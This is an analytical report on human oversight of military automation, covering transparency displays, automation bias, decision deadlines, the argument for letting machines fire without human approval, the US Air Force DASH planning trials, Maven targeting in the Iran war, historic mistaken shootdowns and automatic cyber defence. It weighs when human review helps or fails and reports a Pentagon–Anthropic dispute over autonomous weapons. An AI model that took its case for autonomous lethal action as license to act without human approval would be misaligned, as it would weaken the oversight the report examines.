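| 2 | The reasoning behind it | "Descending towards the ship, far from any civil air route, no reply by radio." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "Could fire in three minutes. Identity 70 per cent certain, based on one radar." |

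The National Academies summarise an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that added these levels one at a time. When the display showed reasoning as well as basic information, people correctly accepted the machine's advice 11 per cent more often and correctly rejected it 12 per cent more often. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejections by a further 14 per cent but correct acceptances by only 2 per cent. Perceived workload did not rise. In this experiment, uncertainty information mainly helped people catch bad advice.

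A review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues found that transparency reduces out-of-the-loop problems. But the National Academies point out that experiments on transparency have shown people very different kinds of information, so it is hard to tell which kinds help. At least one study found that showing uncertainty increased workload, although several others found no increase from greater transparency.

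Transparency can also slow people down. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* describes a 2024 experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. In it, 34 ship's navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, across 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their awareness without adding to their mental workload, and it kept their comprehension of the system's reasoning high even in complex traffic. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display included its reasoning. The researchers urge designers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical. A display that shows the label and its uncertainty first, and gives the reasons only on request, might serve the frigate's officer better.

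Some designers convey information through another sense to avoid crowding the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were watching, and participants reported how many were approaching and from where. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching vehicle, or both.

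With cameras alone, participants' average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, which other aircraft could approach from above and below. Workload was also higher for the drone. With the vest and no screens, the drone score rose to 21.5. Neither use of the vest significantly increased workload, although a modest increase could easily go undetected with 18 participants.

The scores came from SART, a self-rating technique, so they may partly reflect how confident people felt. The vest signalled every hazard correctly, and a tone announced each one about ten seconds into the trial. The result is therefore relevant to designing a good alarm, but it can't show whether someone wearing the vest for a six-hour watch would notice a hazard the vest failed to signal.

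### Explanations after the fact

The National Academies, like Endsley, expect people in fast operations to make decisions from live displays and to leave explanations, which mostly describe past events, until afterwards. Other researchers think people under such pressure are too busy to evaluate the machine, and should study its behavior before the mission and review it afterwards. The navigators' slower comprehension gives this view some support. But software that keeps learning may change after people have trained with it, and the live display would then be their only current information about what it is doing.

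Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, draws the distinction differently, defining transparency as disclosing information and explanation as clarifying it, regardless of timing. Verhagen's experiments suggest that people take on more moral responsibility for a decision when the software explains the decision's possible consequences, which it would have to do beforehand.

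Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. The National Academies cite studies in which this happened even when the explanation contained no meaningful new information. According to the Israeli study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. But if extra detail makes people more willing to approve the software's targets, it may also make them more willing to approve the wrong ones. To test this, an experiment would need to include targets that participants should reject and count how many they approved with and without the detail.

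Language models make this problem more pressing because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to speed up and deepen the analysis of courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff compares before an operation. A more sceptical article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that, in experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College, the models could not calculate reliably or truly reason about geography, and lacked dependable long-term memory.

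Newer models are much better at calculation, so part of that criticism may already be out of date. The risk to awareness would remain even if the models made few mistakes. An officer who measures a route on the map also notices the bridge and the narrow valley, but may miss both when reading a finished paragraph. Faster planning does not show that the staff still understand the plan. A better test would be to put a few errors into a model's plan, count how many the officers find, and then ask them about the terrain.

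### Remedies for over-reliance

Some evidence suggests that training can improve decisions. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, although their training may not be the reason, and the experiment did not measure awareness or workload. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

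Bainbridge's argument implies that lessons about AI would not be enough, because people forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice. On the frigate, officers could regularly identify aircraft from the raw data with the software's labels switched off. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Kahn and colleagues note that even well-trained officers will over-rely on a system if standard procedures call for more trust in it than its accuracy justifies.

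Giving people an active part in the task may also help. This follows from Endsley and Kiris's result, and Verhagen found early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust a software agent when they act jointly with it. However, involving people slows the task down, and speed is often the reason for automating it.

The best evidence for confidence displays is the increase in correct rejections that Mercado and colleagues found. The effects on trust and workload are mixed, and Endsley and Kiris found in another experiment that the way a system shows its confidence affects how long people take to decide. The usefulness of a confidence display also depends on how accurate its confidence figures are. Such a display would have made the US Air Force's overconfident targeting model more misleading.

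Another remedy is to ask for the person's own view before showing the machine's. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, used this order in an online experiment with 90 people, who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the planned landing, made a decision, saw the AI's decision and then made a final one. Some also saw data on the conditions behind the plan, such as dust storms and satellite positions. People without these data initially agreed with the AI about 60 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 to 95 per cent for people who had them. After seeing the AI's decision, every group agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, because people without the data more often changed their answer to match.

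Srivastava and colleagues call it over-reliance when participants changed their answers to match the AI, but their AI was always right, so changing to match it was always correct. The experiment does show that people with the relevant data can more often reach the right answer by themselves. Simply making participants rate each landing chart as good or bad had no significant effect. Participants also had no time limit.

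Neither this experiment nor the aircraft experiments can show whether asking people for their own answer first helps, because everyone answered before seeing the AI's decision. In the aircraft experiments, members of the public still followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time after committing to an answer, so asking first isn't a complete remedy. It does supply the independent judgements needed to measure how reliable people are.

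The most contentious remedy is to plant errors so that supervisors stay alert. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made fewer automation bias errors with aids of varying accuracy, which gives some reason to think this could work. But Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that this would happen quickly, so planted errors might replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

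It seems safer to add test cases than to make the machine fail. An intelligence unit could add old images with known contents to an analyst's queue, including some in which the detector missed a launcher, and tell the analyst the answer immediately afterwards. The test images would also measure errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not. This method would suit the analysis of stored images much better than live air defence, where a false aircraft on the screen could draw the officer's attention away from a real one.

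## How much time there is to decide, and the case for letting machines act

A real-time decision is one made before the action loses its value. The dispatcher who received the hiker's SOS had more than an hour before dark, while a warship's crew may have less than a minute. Finding and identifying the object takes up part of that time, leaving the rest for deciding what to do.

Suppose the frigate's radar first detects an anti-ship missile at 27 km, roughly the distance at which a missile flying 5 metres above the waves would come over the horizon of a radar 20 metres up. The ship must engage the missile before it comes within 6 km, so every step from detection to engagement has to happen while the missile covers 21 km.

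| Missile speed | Time to cover 21 km | Left to decide if identification takes 20 seconds | Left to decide if identification takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 70 seconds | 50 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 23 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide by a factor of 15, because identification still takes 20 seconds. At 1,050 m/s there would be no time left. Automation can also give people time, as the last column shows. Software that identified the faster missile in 5 seconds would leave the officer 18 seconds to decide, and an aircraft overhead that spotted it at 40 km would have almost the same effect.

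Real crews have worked within similar limits. The US destroyer Carney shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis fired from Yemen at ships in the Red Sea. Its captain said that for ballistic missiles the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds", according to Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. In that time the crew had to determine, among other things, whether the missile was heading towards them, Task & Purpose reports. An officer on another destroyer, the Gravely, told reporters that crews might have seconds or minutes, but not "much more than minutes" (KTVZ). These figures come from officers' descriptions rather than measurements.

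In a planned strike, the attacker often chooses the deadline. The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In a briefing transcribed in the U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning. The president gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time, more than nine hours before the attack began. A headquarters building will usually still be there the next day, so the attacker loses little by spending another hour checking it.

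Delay can do harm even in a planned campaign. Caine said the timing of the first wave depended on a "trigger event" carried out by Israeli forces, and the planners wanted surprise. A mobile missile launcher can also drive away while an analyst checks the image. But unlike the frigate's officer, who can't postpone the missile, commanders can check fixed targets before they set a date.

### The argument from speed

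Short deadlines are the basis of the most common argument for letting machines use force without waiting for a person:

1. Some threats arrive faster than people can respond to them.
2. Opponents will automate their forces, so such threats will become more common.
3. In the time available, machines decide at least as well as people.
4. Armed forces should therefore let machines act.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a strong version of this case in March 2026 while explaining the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his main example, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in orbit, would provide the defence. Michael argued that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye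 what to shoot at, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and the system would be "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

Michael added, according to Pirate Wires, that it is impractical to station people in space to fire the weapon. Software might have to distinguish warheads from decoys and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory. Michael also gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base while soldiers are asleep, and pointed to rivals such as China, which could give their own drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy.

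These examples are well chosen because in each one an attack is already under way, the target has nobody on board, and a person would struggle to do the job at all. According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He refused to work by exceptions because nobody could predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account, and had argued that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If Michael's account is right, the two sides disagreed less about whether a machine may ever fire on its own than about whether to permit it in general.

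### Slow people and fast opponents

The first premise is true of the 900 m/s missile, but a short deadline doesn't always rule people out. The Carney's crew had at most a quarter of Michael's 90 seconds. Many missiles arriving together can rule people out, because ten of the slower ones would leave the officer 5 seconds for each instead of 50. A difficult task can also rule people out, since a person who can't tell a decoy from a warhead adds nothing by approving the shot.

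People can also make part of the decision in advance. Before entering dangerous waters, a captain could authorise the ship's system to fire, for the next six hours, at anything that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed. The captain has plenty of time to make this decision, but makes it knowing nothing about the particular object that the system will fire at.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that below five seconds, human judgement is "presumptively unreliable" in many settings. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. In the missile example, any missile faster than 840 m/s would leave less than five seconds, so the ship's defences would need that exemption.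 Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is too short to compare a radar track with the civil air routes or to call the aircraft on the radio.

The second premise is plausible, but an opponent's automation shortens one's own deadlines only in some circumstances, such as when attacks arrive faster or in larger numbers, or when an enemy headquarters can plan quickly enough to move its forces before a strike reaches them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that AI helps American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". An opponent's automation does not shorten the time available to strike a fixed building, because the building cannot move.

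Other steps may slow an armed force that has fallen behind more than human approval does. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that bureaucracy, slow procurement and military culture hold back the Pentagon's use of AI more than ethical rules do. It also expects armed forces to want rules because they need weapons that work as intended. It cites two cyber weapons as examples. Stuxnet spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, spread far beyond Ukraine and caused $10 billion in damage.

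Competition can also make the second premise self-fulfilling, since each side may automate because it expects the other to. In a podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez, a guest describes a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to take part, and asks who would then control escalation and how anyone would end the war. The guest says "we don't have good answers". Expecting opponents to automate is therefore a reason to seek agreed limits as well as to automate.

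### The DASH experiments

Experiments can test the third premise, that machines decide at least as well as people. The best-known public evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of military staff working without them. After the first round, in 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

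In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is 320 seconds per plan for staff and 0.8 seconds for the AI tools, a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives a much lower figure in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Neither article explains why the figures differ, although the lower one may include time that people spent using the tools.

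Some of the machine-made plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team running the experiments, gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Such errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude concluded that a human would need to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans and decide.

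The official account was more favourable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true if the staff also made many mistakes.

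How much time such a tool saves depends on how long its plans take to check. Suppose 70 per cent of plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking the tool's ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. An officer who stops at the first valid plan needs only about three minutes on average, which is a large saving, provided the officer can recognise a bad plan. Generating more plans soon stops helping. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and an officer would need over 200 hours to check one company's solutions at two minutes each.

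In DASH-3, held in September 2025, American, British and Canadian staff faced problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that the staff typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, while AI tools took less than a minute. It adds that 48 per cent of the staff's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tool.

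The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates how good that tool is. If six tools all had a true success rate of 80 per cent and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the best of the six would score about 91 per cent on average, by luck alone. Such luck would not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97, but the Air Force's article gives no scores for the other tools, so readers can't tell whether a typical tool beat the staff. It also gives no score for the best human team.

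The conditions also made the task hard for the human staff. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their usual training. The staff had an hour for problems that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, everyone used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data that staff normally use.

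People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included spreadsheets of weapon performance. The staff often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, and the best software did not. This is an advantage for the software, and staff in a war would also be tired and facing unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the 97 per cent tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People did this work before the timing began, and a headquarters would have to repeat some of it whenever the information changed.

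It is also unclear what "valid" meant. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and its article doesn't say who the judges were, what standard they applied or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. One participating officer described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not perfect. This doesn't contradict the 97 per cent, because a workable plan can still need improvement, but it suggests that the score measured whether a plan met a minimum standard.

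The simulation for DASH-3 could not fully include weather, so people running the exercise announced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. This gap matters particularly because the general's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved weather. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, but Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

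Later rounds have not settled these questions. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three planning steps in an experiment called MASH. A captain said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*), but by then the team had also had a week's practice. The same operators served as the expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Neither article reports what share of the plans were valid.

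The next round, in July 2026, used scenarios with changing rules of engagement and problems that had no perfect answer. These problems are closer to what commanders face but harder to score, because competent judges may disagree about which plans are good. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity.

The DASH results make it likely that well-prepared software can draft some plans much faster than staff under pressure, and with fewer errors. If so, having people check the plans might lower their quality, as Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis for tasks on which the AI was better than people. But the software did not carry out any plans in these experiments, and the planners in DASH-2 received targets that someone had already identified. The frigate's system must first establish that the object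 is a missile, and the planning results are not evidence that it can do this.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that waiting for a person would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. In the missile example, waiting ten seconds for approval does no harm at 300 m/s, because the officer has 50 seconds. At 900 m/s, the same wait could result in the loss of the ship.

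The risk of a mistake also depends on speed. An airliner flies at about 250 m/s, so the software could confuse it with the slower missile if it had no reliable reading of height, but no airliner flies at 900 m/s. In this example, the officer has the most time to decide when confusion with civilians is most likely, and the case for automatic fire is strongest against the faster missile. Speed may not help identify a drone near a base, because an attacker, a friendly unit or a local farmer might all fly it at the same speed.

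This supports letting machines act in narrow defensive roles much like those Michael described, but not the general permission he wanted. He is right that nobody can list every use of AI over the next 20 years, but that also means nobody can yet have tested whether the software would be safe in those uses, or know how much harm its mistakes would do.

People also remain responsible when a system fires automatically. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear earlier, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that US policy and law essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system. A captain who authorises automatic fire for six hours would therefore have to answer for what the system does in that time.

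### Scarlet Dragon and the war in Iran

The US military also uses AI to speed up attacks in which a person formally approves each target. The best-known measure of the gain comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

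Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise. The report gives no figures, such as targets per hour or errors, to support the claim that the two groups performed equally well. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, whereas the exercises used simulations and practice targets. The count of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the people at the 21 or more companies that helped develop the software. A large saving in staff is believable, since analysts no longer had to copy data between systems, but the hundredfold figure is an impression from people close to the project. CSIS repeats the claim by quoting Probasco, so it adds no independent evidence.

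Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that rate, 20 people working on separate targets would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds if every decision needed two people.

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including headquarters, command centres, ships, missile sites and air defences (Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026)). CSIS says that Maven helped and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that ratio. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and more than 100 aircraft took part in the opening wave.

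Critics worry that such speed leaves too little time for review. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". If 1,000 targets were reviewed one after another over 24 hours, each would get about 86 seconds. But a headquarters can work on many targets at once, and with 20 teams working around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes.

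The same calculation for longer periods uses two editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), one covering the first 13 days and the other dated 6 April, the 38th day.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Time each, one at a time | Time each, 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | 460 | 3 minutes | 62 minutes |
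| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | 340 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |

The 20 teams are an assumption, and so is the idea that all the review took place on the days of the strikes. Caine described many of the targets as "pre-planned". If 20 teams had worked eight hours a day for the previous 30 days, they could have spent nearly five hours on each of the first 1,000 targets. CENTCOM's total after 48 hours was just over 1,250, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. If the two counts are comparable, the second day added only about 250, which suggests that the first day drew on a prepared list.

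The review time could also be much shorter than the times in the table. If 20 teams prepared the targets but one officer had to approve them all on the day, the officer would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so if they rejected half, the time for each would halve.

The rate of strikes alone therefore can't show how well anyone reviewed the targets. To judge that, an investigator would need to know how many people examined each target, when they did so, what evidence they saw and how often they said no. The later weeks of the war would be more revealing than the first day, because planners could not have spent months checking targets found during the fighting. Even long preparation doesn't guarantee accurate targeting, since a US missile reportedly hit the school in Minab on the first day, after planners had had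 months to check their data.

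## What can go wrong when machines act without review

A short deadline can justify letting a machine act without waiting for approval, but the wait has a use. It gives someone a chance to notice that the action rests on a mistake. When nobody has that chance, four things can go wrong:

- The machine picture is wrong and the machine acts on it at once. The frigate's system classifies an airliner as a missile and fires.
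- One error recurs across many decisions. Every ship with the same software misclassifies airliners on the same route.
- An enemy deceives the sensors or the model. A bomber transmits an airliner's code, or cheap drones imitate missiles until the ship runs out of ammunition.
- Automated systems react to each other. Two ships' systems each treat the other's targeting radar as the start of an attack.

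Much of the public evidence on faulty situation awareness comes from inquiries into mistaken shootdowns. People took part in the cases below, so none shows what a fully automatic weapon would have done. But the inquiries recorded both what the computer had calculated and what the crew knew, which helps show what human review contributed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator approves (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot,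 recalls that the Army at first advised against automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

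The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into what happened on the night of 22 March, when the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

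The crew had few ways to find out that the computer was wrong. The main one was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF code | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Unencrypted IFF code | The battery had not loaded the codes |
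| The wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| Waiting for the flight path to change | The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft, but the crew had only about a minute |

The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft, so a crew that took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. Loading the unencrypted codes might not have produced a reply. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and found no firm evidence that the transponder ever answered a signal during the mission.

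FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, write that operators have only about 15 seconds to veto a launch in automatic mode, though this may cover just the system's own countdown. The British summary does not name the mode, but it attributes the launch to the crew. If the crew did launch, there was a human review, but it failed because the reviewers had little information except the machine's own output, and because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

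The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot engaged nine missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Its two mistaken engagements amounted to an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of all engagements because there were so few real targets. False alarms can outnumber real ones in security screening for the same reason.

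There are two accounts of how the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official one. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then made the same mistake. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

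In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire yet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before any launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired automatically. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile where it was sent and detected the F/A-18 instead.

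Hawley studied the inquiry documents but published this account 14 years after the event, and the official summary does not explain what misled the operators. The public record does not show which version is right, and the versions have different implications for human review.

In the official version, three groups of people examined the track, and each new opinion added confidence but not necessarily evidence. Suppose one track in 1,000 at each battery is false. If the errors were independent, both batteries would be wrong together about once in a million, but if interference between their radars caused both errors, this could happen nearly once in 1,000. Cummings and colleagues describe false targets as a known problem when Patriot batteries operate close together. In Hawley's version, commanders had added a human check, but an officer accidentally removed it, having forgotten or never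 known which mode the batteries were in.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Before the change, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. No more missiles came after the change, so the delay did no harm, but requiring approval would have weakened the defence if the attacks had continued.

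Hawley also doubts that requiring human control means much by itself. He argues that an automated system "in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is fully automated in practice.

### USS Vincennes

In the Patriot cases, the machine's picture of the situation was wrong. On USS Vincennes, a US cruiser in the Persian Gulf, the computer measured an aircraft's movements correctly, but the crew got them wrong.

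On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but the captain's team told him it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

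The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) traced the airliner's F-14 label to a single military IFF signal. The operator had set the equipment's range to the area around the airfield, and the setting did not follow a moving target automatically, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner kept the F-14 label even though the signal never reappeared.

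The altitude error is harder to explain, because the sailor who kept reporting a descent had a console that would have shown a climb. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress perceives what they already expect. The officer advising the captain had the correct figures on a console in front of him but relied on the sailor's reports.

*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), describes another possible source of the error. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system then matched it with a track from another ship, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. It reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the reply that it was descending at 450 knots described the jet, not the airliner. *The Vicennes incident* also gives the change of numbers as one possible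 explanation.

If Cox is right, the machine contributed to the crew's error even though its measurements were accurate, because it changed the meaning of a number people were using to talk to each other and the captain did not notice.

Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. Aegis could measure the aircraft's height but could not identify its type, and US guidance in the region labelled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A program that fired at any such track that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would have shot down Flight 655 even while correctly recording its climb. Requiring a descent as well would have prevented this, but an attacker could have exploited that rule by climbing.

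Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal".

Events on board USS Sides make a stronger case for human review. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing gradually, with no electronic emissions typical of an F-14. He had the ship's missile radar illuminate it. A fighter would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not. From his own ship's evidence, Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he did not pass his conclusion on to its captain, who was deciding whether to fire.

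Mistaken shootdowns have continued with newer equipment. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was operating with and narrowly missed a second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, following a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Automatic cyber defence

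Computer networks already rely on security software that acts without human approval. It can delete or quarantine a file, stop a program, lock a user's account, block traffic from an address or cut a computer off from the network, and often a person sees what it did only afterwards.

Machines are allowed to act without review because some attacks spread faster than people can respond. When the Slammer worm appeared in January 2003, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If an analyst had taken one minute to approve a block, infections would have doubled about seven times, turning one infected machine into more than 100.

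Whether automatic action is justified depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a computer is infected, *A* the damage from leaving an infected computer connected, and *F* the damage from isolating a clean one. Isolation does less harm on average when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*A* + *F*).

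Suppose an infected office laptop would cause £50,000 of damage before an analyst could look at it, while isolating a clean laptop costs £100 in lost work. Isolating a laptop is then worthwhile if the probability of infection is above 100 ÷ 50,100, or about 0.2 per cent, which means nearly 500 laptops could be clean for each infected one. But if the computer runs the frigate's radar during an attack, wrongly isolating it might do as much harm as leaving an infection alone, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A sensible policy could isolate the laptop automatically but ask a person before isolating the radar computer.

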